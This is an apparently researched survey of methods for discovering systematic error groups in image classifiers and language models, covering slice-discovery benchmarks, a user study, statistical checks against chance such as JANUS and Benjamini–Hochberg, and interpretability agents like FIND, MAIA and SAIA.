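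Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten networks where merging was worst. In eight of them, they could easily tell apart by eye the true slices that the clustering algorithm had failed to separate. This suggests that a person looking at the map might do better than the algorithm, though the team did not test this in a controlled study.

Narrow slices are harder to find mainly because they contain fewer pictures. Each feature has two equally likely values, so adding a feature to the definition roughly halves the number of matching pictures. A slice defined by seven features is about a quarter the size of one defined by five. If a cluster contains 120 pictures from a slice and 10 ordinary neighbours, 92% of it comes from the slice. With only 30 pictures from the slice and the same 10 neighbours, the share drops to 75% and the cluster fails the threshold.

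Unlike the other methods, Spotlight found narrow slices about as well as broad ones in the synthetic test. But its results depended on the minimum group size. Two settings had the same average discovery rate of 0.88 during tuning but differed clearly in how well they found slices of different sizes. There may be no single right setting for a model with both broad and narrow slices.

### The same test on photographs

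For the COCO test, the classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A broad slice was a single kind of object, such as zebras. A narrow one also required a second object to be present or absent, as in "elephants with people".

The team tried to plant slices in 90 classifiers and kept the 65 in which the share of objects detected dropped by at least 20 points in every intended slice. It also lowered both scoring thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. Even with these easier rules, the best method found fewer than half of the slices. The team warns against treating SpotCheck's discovery rates as predictions for realistic data.

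They could not calculate false discovery rates for the photographs, because classifiers trained on real pictures also have weaknesses that nobody planted.

The more slices the team tried to plant in a classifier, the less likely the classifier was to learn the narrow ones, so classifiers with three slices had a larger proportion of broad ones than classifiers with one. To separate the effect of the number of slices from the effect of their narrowness, the team trained more classifiers, varying only one of these at a time. Discovery rates generally fell as the number of slices rose, and all four methods were worse at finding narrow slices.

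PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain. Each discovery rate has a standard error of 0.05, so a gap of 0.10 could easily arise by chance. PlaneSpot's advantage came from classifiers with several slices, and Domino did better on classifiers with a single broad slice.

### The user study

A slice discovery method returns a group of pictures, but a developer needs a statement such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza" to decide what to do. Johnson and colleagues studied how often people arrive at a true statement. They trained a COCO classifier without planting any flaws and looked at its failures on aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices each from PlaneSpot, Domino and a baseline that picked misclassified pictures at random, for a total of 60.

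The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, the screen showed up to 20 pictures, with a red border around those the classifier got wrong. Participants described a group of pictures they thought the model did badly on, marked the pictures that fitted their description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

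This produced 180 hypotheses. To check one, the researchers used CLIP to rank pictures of the object by their similarity to the description, then went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They chose the pictures without knowing which method had led to the description or how well the classifier did on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the object. The researchers found the required minimum of 15 matching pictures for 136 of the hypotheses.

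Of the hypotheses the researchers could check, 35% were correct when people saw random errors, 49% when they saw PlaneSpot's slices and 73% when they saw Domino's. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's weaker result is more believable because the researchers invented PlaneSpot.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers chose the pictures for the check. CLIP tends to give higher scores to clear, unobstructed views. The classifier recognised 88% of the broccoli in the pictures that CLIP scored as most typical, but only 58% in the whole test set. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways.

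| How the researchers checked a hypothesis | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures most similar to the description, against typical pictures of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| The same pictures, against all pictures of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Pictures that fit the description better than the object's name alone, against all pictures of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

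Domino was significantly better than random errors in all three analyses, while PlaneSpot never was. The statistical tests treated the hypotheses as independent, but three people described each slice and all the slices came from one classifier, so the tests understate the uncertainty.

The user study's results are much less reassuring than SpotCheck's false discovery rates. In the main analysis, 27% of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong, as were 51% of those based on PlaneSpot's. The two measures aren't equivalent, because SpotCheck scores groups of pictures and the user study scores what people conclude from them. Developers act on those conclusions, so the user study is the better guide to how often these methods mislead them.

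### Why a coherent group can mislead

Many earlier evaluations treated it as a good sign when a person could describe most of the pictures in a slice. Domino and PlaneSpot both clearly beat the baseline of random errors on this measure. People marked about 13 of the 20 pictures as fitting their description for each method, compared with about 9 for random errors. They also found the methods' slices easier to describe.

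Among the hypotheses based on Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices, the number of pictures that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). When at least 15 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The sample of roughly 85 hypotheses is too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

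Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods show an unrepresentative sample of each group. In the earlier example of zebras with people, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of zebras, 200 of them with people, and the classifier recognises 90% of the zebras whether or not people are present. It misses 100 zebras, 20 of them with people. A method that groups errors by content may return exactly those 20 and none of the 180 pictures of zebras with people that the classifier got right, which makes the accuracy on zebras with people look like 0% when it is really 90%.

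A coherent group of errors may show only that a type of picture is common, not that the classifier is especially inaccurate on it. A classifier that is 90% accurate on a type of picture will still make about 20 errors on 200 pictures of that type.

This also casts doubt on rankings that reward coherence. Konforti and colleagues rank CB-SLICE's groups by how similar the pictures are and how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer, with a penalty for very small groups. CB-SLICE forms groups only from misclassified pictures, so the missed zebras with people could score highly on both measures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of coherence that needs no labels for the true slices. Such a measure can help find coherent groups, but these can still be unrepresentative samples.

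The errors in a group can also share a cause even when the pictures don't look alike. Wang and colleagues define a slice, or group, as coherent if its errors have the same cause in the training data. On ImageNet, InfEmbed produced a group that mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training pictures that contributed most to the errors all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A reviewer who judged the group by appearance alone might have dismissed it. The clock-hand explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the pictures.

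People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. This probably understates the disagreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. A single reviewer's description is therefore only one possible reading of a slice, and it would help to collect several and test each.

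### Checking descriptions on new pictures

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports a less favourable test of Domino. The researchers applied it to two strong ImageNet classifiers and used two methods to generate the descriptions automatically. With one method 62% of the descriptions were nonsensical or left out the object in question, and with the other 33% were. One of these was "a photo of setup by banana".

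The researchers then collected new web pictures that matched the remaining descriptions. The more accurate classifier failed on 7–9% of these, compared with 11% of ImageNet's pictures of the same objects and 1% of generic web photographs of those objects. So Domino's descriptions picked out pictures that were harder than generic photographs but no harder than the original test data. One description, of a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, was clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of matching pictures.

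The result may differ from Domino's 73% in the user study because people wrote the descriptions in that study and because its classifier was much weaker, so it probably had more real weaknesses to find. The errors of a very accurate classifier may have little in common.

The same paper describes AdaVision, a tool that lets people test an idea while they are still forming it. A user types a description, sees how the classifier does on matching web pictures, and revises the description. The classifier failed on 28% of new pictures that fitted the resulting descriptions. This figure favours AdaVision, because the researchers selected the five descriptions per object with the most failures. Even so, the users found real shortcuts, including one classifier's tendency to predict "microwave" when a picture showed a kitchen worktop.

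Another approach is to find every example that fits a description, including those the model got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, do this for text with a tool called SemSlicer. If a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims, SemSlicer uses a language model to label every comment in the dataset as about Muslims or not. This can find comments that a search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss. The developer can then measure accuracy on the whole group, which avoids the zebra problem as long as the labels are reasonably accurate. SemSlicer tests a suspicion somebody already has, so it complements slice discovery but can't replace it.

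### Whether planted slices resemble natural ones

Planted slices may be easier to find than natural ones. SpotCheck's networks fail on nearly every picture in a planted slice and almost never outside it, while a natural slice is more likely to show a moderate drop in accuracy.

Mislabelling may also favour methods that use the classifier's own activations. To get one combination of features wrong and everything else right, a network has to learn to recognise that combination, so its activations will tend to separate those pictures from the rest. If a network fails because it never learned to detect something, its activations need not separate the pictures. This might explain why PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's activations, did better than Domino on planted slices but worse on the natural errors in the user study. The evidence for a reversal is weak, since the difference between the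 two methods in the user study's main analysis was not quite significant.

SpotCheck contains only slices planted by mislabelling, so it doesn't test how well the methods find Clever Hans strategies. The correlation slices in Domino's benchmark are closer to such strategies.

Plumb and colleagues also used PlaneSpot's maps to examine weaknesses that earlier researchers had found in real classifiers. Many appeared as small clusters or scattered outliers that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss. Some were split across several parts of the map. For one classifier that struggled with ties when no person was present, cats wearing ties formed a separate group. Other weaknesses had no clear edge. One classifier did badly on baseball gloves held by people away from a baseball field, and its confidence fell gradually towards that part of the map, across pictures mostly taken on baseball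 fields.

The user study used no planted slices, so Johnson and colleagues could measure how many of the participants' hypotheses were true, but not how many weaknesses the participants missed.

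## Error groups in language models, and the check against chance

When researchers asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it wrongly answered "Montreal". Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* to ask whether the model treats cold places as northern ones. GPT-5 also wrongly said that a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would be a move south. But both questions also ask for a one-word answer and compare cities on different continents. Any of these properties could define the error slice, and nobody has a complete list of such properties to search.

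### Deciding what counts as an error

The methods for image classifiers start from a list of right and wrong answers. But a chatbot's reply to a request for advice has no correct label, so researchers must first choose a scoring rule.

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restrict their search to questions whose answers software can verify, for example by running code or searching the web. They argue that otherwise an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can look like a failure of the model. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to each word of an existing text and looks for contexts in which one model consistently predicts better, which requires no definition of an error. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores open-ended replies by how often they win a comparison with another model's replies.

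A poor scoring rule can create error groups. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. In one group of requests, small models such as Zephyr-7B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The group was real, but GPT-4 ranked low in it because of a problem with the voting rather than a weakness in the model.

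### Letting a language model propose the properties

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEIM, an early benchmark for text, and Edisa, a variant of Domino's mixture model. DEIM used a fixed list of 38 features, including negation, sentence length and the religion of people mentioned. On test sets that mixed errors sharing one feature with randomly chosen examples, Edisa had an average recall of 59%, compared with 54% for Domino, and both had a precision of 19%. *CASPER* (2026) notes that Edisa works only on classification datasets and encoder-only models, an older type that reads text but does not generate it.

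Later methods ask a language model to write the properties. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 read samples from two collections of text and proposed 60 hypotheses about how they differed. A second language model checked each hypothesis against the texts, and a statistical test removed the weak ones.

EvalTree uses a language model to name the ability that each question in a benchmark tests, arranges the abilities in a tree from broad to narrow, and measures accuracy at each branch. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that need trigonometry. Each branch includes the questions the model got right, so this method avoids the problem in the zebra example, where the group of zebras with people contained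 only errors.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, start from the wrong answers instead. A language model names the first major mistake in each one, and can compare it with other models' correct answers to the same question. Further calls to the model merge these labels into categories. From about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets, they obtained 17 categories. The second most common was leaving out something the question asked for. To check the categories, they had another model choose between the assigned category and a random one. It picked the assigned one 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random category will often be plainly wrong. Because the method categorizes only wrong answers, it can describe how models fail but cannot show which questions make failure more likely.

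ProbeLLM partly solves this problem. It clusters failures by the question and a description of the mistake, then pairs failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. The language model that describes the cluster can use these pairs to judge where the failures stop.

### How many human labels a slice needs

Someone who suspects a pattern still has to work out which inputs belong to it. Active slice discovery tries to reduce this work. A person labels a few examples as inside or outside the slice, meaning the set of inputs that fit the pattern, and a small classifier learns from those labels. The classifier then selects another example for the person to label, and the cycle repeats. The selection rules that worked best chose the examples the classifier was least certain about.

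Zhang, Wald and colleagues tested the approach on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and other properties. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to represent each comment in two ways. The first was the activations of the model's next-to-last layer. The second came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

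Slices based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, while slices based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. The table gives the best results for "disagree".

| Representation | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Layer activations | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
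| Sparse autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The first row used 2% of the available labels. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers measured each method at the point where it did best on the test data, and a user would not know when to stop. Accuracy is also a weak measure for small slices. If a slice contains a fifth of the comments, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time.

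The sparse autoencoder features helped the linear classifier, but the neural network did better with ordinary activations and careful tuning. All the slices already had names, so the experiment measured the effort needed to trace a known group, not the chance of discovering an unknown one.

### Why long lists produce false findings

Language models make candidates cheap, but each extra candidate is another opportunity for coincidence. Suppose a researcher tests *m* properties that have nothing to do with a model's errors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

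$$1-(1-0.05)^m.$$

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes that the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% significance threshold exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100. The strongest pattern is also likely to look stronger than it is, because the largest of many differences tends to be one that chance has inflated.

EvalTree, for example, runs a statistical test at many branches of its tree. Zeng and colleagues say that they do not correct for the number of tests, and they leave users to account for it when choosing the accuracy threshold.

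The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard correction. It starts from each candidate's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the property is irrelevant. It sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *r* that satisfies

$$p_{(r)}\le \frac{qr}{L},$$

where *q* is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. It then accepts the first *r* candidates. With ten candidates and *q* = 0.10, a single candidate needs a p-value of 0.01 or less to pass alone. Six can pass together if the largest of their p-values is at most 0.06.

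### How JANUS checks a pattern

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduce JANUS, a procedure for deciding which proposed error patterns to report. A person or another system must supply a list of yes/no properties, called descriptors, and JANUS will not detect anything missing from the list. It splits the evaluation questions into a discovery set and a holdout set, then works in four steps.

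1. For each property *g*, it calculates the lift on the discovery set, which is the error rate among questions with the property minus the error rate among the rest:

$$\text{lift}(g)=\text{err}(g=1)-\text{err}(g=0).$$

2. It makes decoys by shuffling the yes/no values of randomly chosen properties across the questions. A decoy keeps the group sizes of the original property but has no connection with the errors, so its lift shows what chance can produce.
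3. It chooses the lowest threshold *τ* at which the estimated false discovery proportion is at most 10%. If *R(τ)* of the *L* properties and *D(τ)* of the *K* decoys have a lift of at least *τ* in either direction, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}.$$

4. It recalculates the lift of each selected property on the holdout set. JANUS confirms the property if the lift has the same sign as before and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough questions in both groups.

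Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 10 decoys have a lift of at least 25 points. Since 5% of the decoys passed, about 0.5 of the 10 properties should pass by chance. The estimated share of passing properties that passed by chance is 0.5/6, or 8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 7 properties and 24 decoys pass when the threshold is lowered to 20 points, the estimate rises to 1.2/7, or 17%, which is too high.

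The 10% limit applies to the estimated share of false findings, and the true share can be higher. If no decoy reaches the threshold, the estimate is zero, even though chance could still have produced the pattern.

### The 160-question audit

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a task with a difficulty they had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to find renewal codes in documents made of linked tables. In half the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The questions also varied in four other ways, such as whether the tables contained confusingly similar rows. The candidates were these five properties and five combinations of them.

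The model answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% with the long chain of lookups and 7.5% without it, a lift of 57.5 points. In one error it gave the vendor's identifier, the result of the first lookup, instead of the code. This is consistent with stopping the lookups too early, though the answer alone does not show how the model reached it.

JANUS confirmed six properties.

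| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| Long chain, indirect question and similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% |
| Long chain and similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Long chain and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% |

The first five groups reflect a single pattern, and reading them separately would be misleading. Of the 80 long-chain questions, 40 had tables written as running text. The model got 23 of those wrong, compared with 29 of the other 40. Running text therefore went with fewer errors among long-chain questions, even though "long chain and running text" is listed as a confirmed error pattern. The combination passed the check against chance because the comparison group included short-chain questions, which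 were much easier. The check can show that a group has more errors than the rest, but not which part of the group's description matters.

The main result does not depend on one particular split of the questions. Repantis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random splits. JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 and the pattern for rows near the ends of tables in 144.

### Two benchmarks with no confirmed patterns

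The researchers then tested the same model on samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue and 59 of 115 on LongBench v2. None of the 7 eligible properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage.

SliceLine, an earlier program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, did return groups, with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. One LongBench v2 group combined shorter documents, a high overlap between question and document, and a low density of names and similar phrases. JANUS did not test these combinations, so its result does not refute them, but nobody has confirmed them either.

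A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why candidates need to be checked against chance. Of 34 candidates, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one had a p-value below 0.05: a high density of names and similar phrases, which was associated with an error rate 36 points lower. Its p-value of 0.008 would look convincing if it were the only hypothesis tested, but among 34 irrelevant properties, an average of about 0.28 would have a p-value that low by chance. The property did not pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and on the holdout set the difference shrank from 36 points to 5. There may still be a small real difference.

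### Two kinds of error

Repantis and colleagues used simulations to estimate how often JANUS makes mistakes. To measure false reports, they shuffled the model's errors across the questions, so any pattern JANUS found had to be false. To measure missed patterns, they simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a chosen amount. The Benjamini–Hochberg figures use the same holdout check and a *q* of 0.10.

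| Setting | Any false report: JANUS | Any false report: Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS confirms a real 15-point difference | Difference JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160-question audit | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

False reports on LongBench v2 are common because there were only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If no property matters, the 141 lifts behave roughly like draws from one pool, and the largest belongs to a proposed property about 41/141, or 29%, of the time. No decoy then matches that property, so the estimate is zero and the property passes the discovery stage. The measured rate at that stage was 23%, perhaps below 29% because some properties overlap and because a decoy that ties with a property counts against it. In a further simulation, using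 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the share of runs with a false confirmed pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%.

This evidence gives little reason to prefer JANUS to Benjamini–Hochberg for a fixed list of yes/no properties. The two selected the same six properties in the 160-question audit, and Benjamini–Hochberg raised fewer false alarms. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better, and they don't show which method finds more patterns, because they simulated missed patterns only for JANUS.

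### What the safeguards cost

The chance of detecting a real pattern is called statistical power. An approximate calculation shows where it goes in an audit of 160 questions. Suppose a property applies to half the questions and raises the error rate from 40% to 55%. With *n* questions, the observed difference varies around 15 points with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{n/2}+\frac{0.40\times0.60}{n/2}},$$

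which is about 8 points for 160 questions and 11 points for 80.

A researcher who tests only this property on all 160 questions needs an observed difference of about 15 points to pass an ordinary 5% test. Setting half the questions aside raises this to about 22 points. With 10 candidates and 200 decoys, if only one property passes, at most two decoys can match it. This is roughly a 1% test and requires a difference of about 29 points. The property must then show a difference of at least 10 points on the other 80 questions, which it does about two thirds of the time.

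| Procedure | Chance of detecting the 15-point difference |
|---|---|
| One property chosen in advance, 5% test on all 160 questions | 48% |
| The same test on 80 questions | 27% |
| A 1% test on 80 questions | 11% |
| A 1% test on 80 questions, then the holdout check | 7% |

The final figure is close to the 8.7% in the simulation. Each safeguard removes false findings, but with so few questions it also removes most of the real ones. The empty results on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 are weak evidence that the model had no error patterns there, because a moderate pattern would probably have gone unreported.

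By the same approximation, using about 1,300 questions instead of 160, with 650 in each half, would give the 15-point difference a 90% chance of passing each stage and about an 80% chance overall. Rare strategies would be even harder to detect. A strategy that affects 1% of inputs would appear in only one or two of the 160 questions, but the audit required at least eight on each side of a comparison in each half. More questions wouldn't help detect differences smaller than 10 points, because the holdout check rejects them more reliably as the measurements become more precise. Somebody looking for such differences would have to lower the 10-point minimum before seeing the holdout results.

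## FIND and MAIA: agents that run experiments on parts of a network

JANUS can only examine existing questions, which may include too few examples of a rare strategy. An interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools, can create more inputs. It forms hypotheses about another model, or part of one, and runs experiments to test them.

The agent works in a loop:

1. It writes down one or more hypotheses, such as "this neuron responds to bow ties".
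2. It chooses or makes inputs that would tell the hypotheses apart, such as a picture of a dog in a bow tie and one of a child in a bow tie.
3. It runs the network on these inputs and reads the neuron's activations.
4. It revises the hypotheses and returns to the second step, or stops and reports a description.

### FIND: functions with known answers

Nobody knows what most neurons in a trained network respond to, which makes it hard to check an agent's report. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions whose behavior is already known. A thousand take numbers, a thousand take strings of letters, and the other 275 imitate parts of a language model. Some of these 275 score words by how closely they relate to a concept, such as road transport, or to either of two concepts. Others map an input to a related fact,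 such as a country to its capital.

The agent can run a function on inputs of its choice and read the outputs, but it can't see how the function works. Some functions also depart from their usual rule on some inputs. One returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. Some numeric functions return random values on an interval 5 to 20 units long, and the agent has to find the interval.

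For numeric functions, the agent writes code $g$ that should reproduce the true function $f$. The code counts as a success if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}<0.1$$

for inputs between −128 and 128. For string functions, the code must give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. To score descriptions in words, another language model reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

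The table gives success rates for GPT-4, the best of the four language models tested. In the "examples only" column, GPT-4 described the function from ten fixed inputs without running experiments. In the last column, it started with those inputs and then ran experiments.

| Type of function and answer | Agent alone | Examples only | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, code | 33% | – | – |
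| Strings, code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings, description | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts, description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations, description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its scores in the two rows for strings depended heavily on the scoring rule. It scored 82% when a description only had to point to the right example, and 23% when its code had to be exactly right.

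The examples helped because the agent's own search was narrow. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to the *New York Times*. But two of the ten fixed inputs came from a list that people had written for the function being tested, which gave the agent a strong hint.

The agents often captured the overall behaviour of a function but missed local details. Sparse sampling is one reason, since an agent that tests every tenth number has only an even chance of hitting an interval 5 units long. An agent can also misread the data it has. In one published run, GPT-4 tested a function at every whole number from −50 to 50. The output fell from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rose from about 4 to 8, but the agent reported that the fall came between −6 and 0. Under the formula above, the agent's code has an error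 of only about 0.04, so it counts as a success. The misplaced fall affects a small part of the range, as would many of the local faults that a search for unanticipated strategies is meant to find.

Schwettmann and colleagues say FIND tests "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities, because it doesn't measure whether an agent can learn anything useful about a real model.

### MAIA: experiments on image models

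Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the loop to real image networks. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It writes short Python programs that combine several tools:

- one finds the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and highlights the region responsible;
- one generates pictures from a written description;
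- one edits a picture according to an instruction, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt;
- one asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the current hypotheses, to describe the pictures or say what they have in common.

The team used MAIA to describe 100 neurons in each of three image networks. Eight human experts described a quarter of these neurons with the same tools. The experts needed a median of 7 rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones. For comparison, the team used MILAN, an earlier system that describes a neuron from a fixed set of pictures.

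To score the descriptions, the team had a language model write prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and for unrelated pictures. The team pooled the prompts from all the methods, and another language model picked the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator then drew the pictures. If a description is good, the pictures from its best-fitting prompts should activate the neuron strongly.

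On this measure MAIA beat MILAN for all three networks. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect, another automatic method that runs no experiments, was less clear. On ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, the pictures chosen for MAIA's descriptions had an average activation of 3.50, compared with 1.33 for the unrelated pictures. The figures for CLIP-Dissect were 3.37 and 1.14, a slightly larger gap. On CLIP's image network, the gap was 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA.

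Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this scoring method mainly compares descriptions with one another and is informative only if some method has produced relevant prompts. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but every method reports only trains, the pool of prompts may contain no dogs, in which case the scores will not reveal the omission.

A second test used real photographs. People read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of ImageNet pictures strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

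| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

MAIA's descriptions were again more useful than MILAN's, but the experts' were the most useful, especially for DINO, a network trained without labels. MAIA came closer to the experts on 85 artificial neurons, which the team built from an object detector so that they would know the right answer. For these neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time.

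### Dog breeds and biased classes

Describing neurons is useful here only if it helps to find faulty strategies. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two such applications.

The first used a classifier of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appeared against a particular background in the training pictures, but the pairings changed in the test pictures. The classifier's last hidden layer had 512 neurons, and the team used a standard statistical method to select the 50 most informative. MAIA ran experiments on each one to judge whether it responded to a single breed regardless of background, and kept 22. The team then trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons, using data with the original misleading pairings.

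| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512, original classifier | 73.1% |
| The 50 selected statistically | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 23 of the 50, chosen from GPT-4V's captions of their strongest pictures | 69.0% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen using data without the misleading pairings | 86.5% |

MAIA's choice added about 6 percentage points to the accuracy of the 50 neurons. The same language model, GPT-4V, did much worse when it wrote captions from pictures alone, which suggests that the experiments mattered. The team did not tell MAIA which background went with which breed, but it listed the four breeds and five backgrounds and defined a faulty neuron as one that responded to several breeds or depended on something other than the dog. MAIA therefore tested each neuron for a type of fault that people had already described.

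In the second, more open-ended application, the team connected MAIA to ResNet-152's output for one ImageNet class at a time. MAIA was asked to find settings in which the classifier gave that class a lower probability, or a subset of the class to which it gave a higher one. The team suggested looking for biases of gender, ethnicity, context and breed. MAIA reported biases for some classes and uniform behaviour for others, such as "flagpole". The team calls the experiment exploratory, says it revealed only broad categories of failure, and does not say how many of the reported biases were real.

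The paper also documents confirmation bias in MAIA. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs, then stopped experimenting and reported a description that was too specific to that picture. Its instructions may have contributed, because they told it to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments. An agent following that rule would ignore a picture that fails to activate the neuron when the hypothesis predicts it should, which is good evidence against the hypothesis.

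The image tools caused other mistakes. The editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and the generator was unreliable for some requests, such as a flagpole without a flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check to the end of MAIA's loop. After their agent, SAIA, reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of its language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator makes the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, SAIA reads the results and starts a new round of experiments. In one run, SAIA first concluded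 that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The check showed that the high scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis.

To test SAIA, the team built 130 object detectors that each relied on a known attribute, such as a car detector that favoured beaches. The 18 kinds of attribute included colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each detector combined an existing object detector with a second network that looked for the attribute, rather than using a network trained to have the fault. The score fell if the attribute was missing.

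On average, SAIA's conclusions predicted the detectors' scores better after each round of checking. They also predicted the scores better than the conclusions of an agent like MAIA without the check. This measure favours SAIA because it is almost the same test that SAIA uses to decide whether to continue. To make the comparison fairer, the team also ran ten unchecked agents and kept the best of their conclusions, which still did worse than SAIA's. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared the conclusions with the true answer and chose SAIA's over each alternative in 59–62% of cases when the reliance was strong, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

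Another ten detectors relied on two attributes each. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes for four of them. The other five required only one of the two, and SAIA identified both attributes for one detector and neither for three. The agent without the check never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped once they had found one attribute. The sample is tiny, but the result matters here because a model that can use either of two cues has two strategies. When a model had several faults, slice discovery methods also found a smaller share of them.

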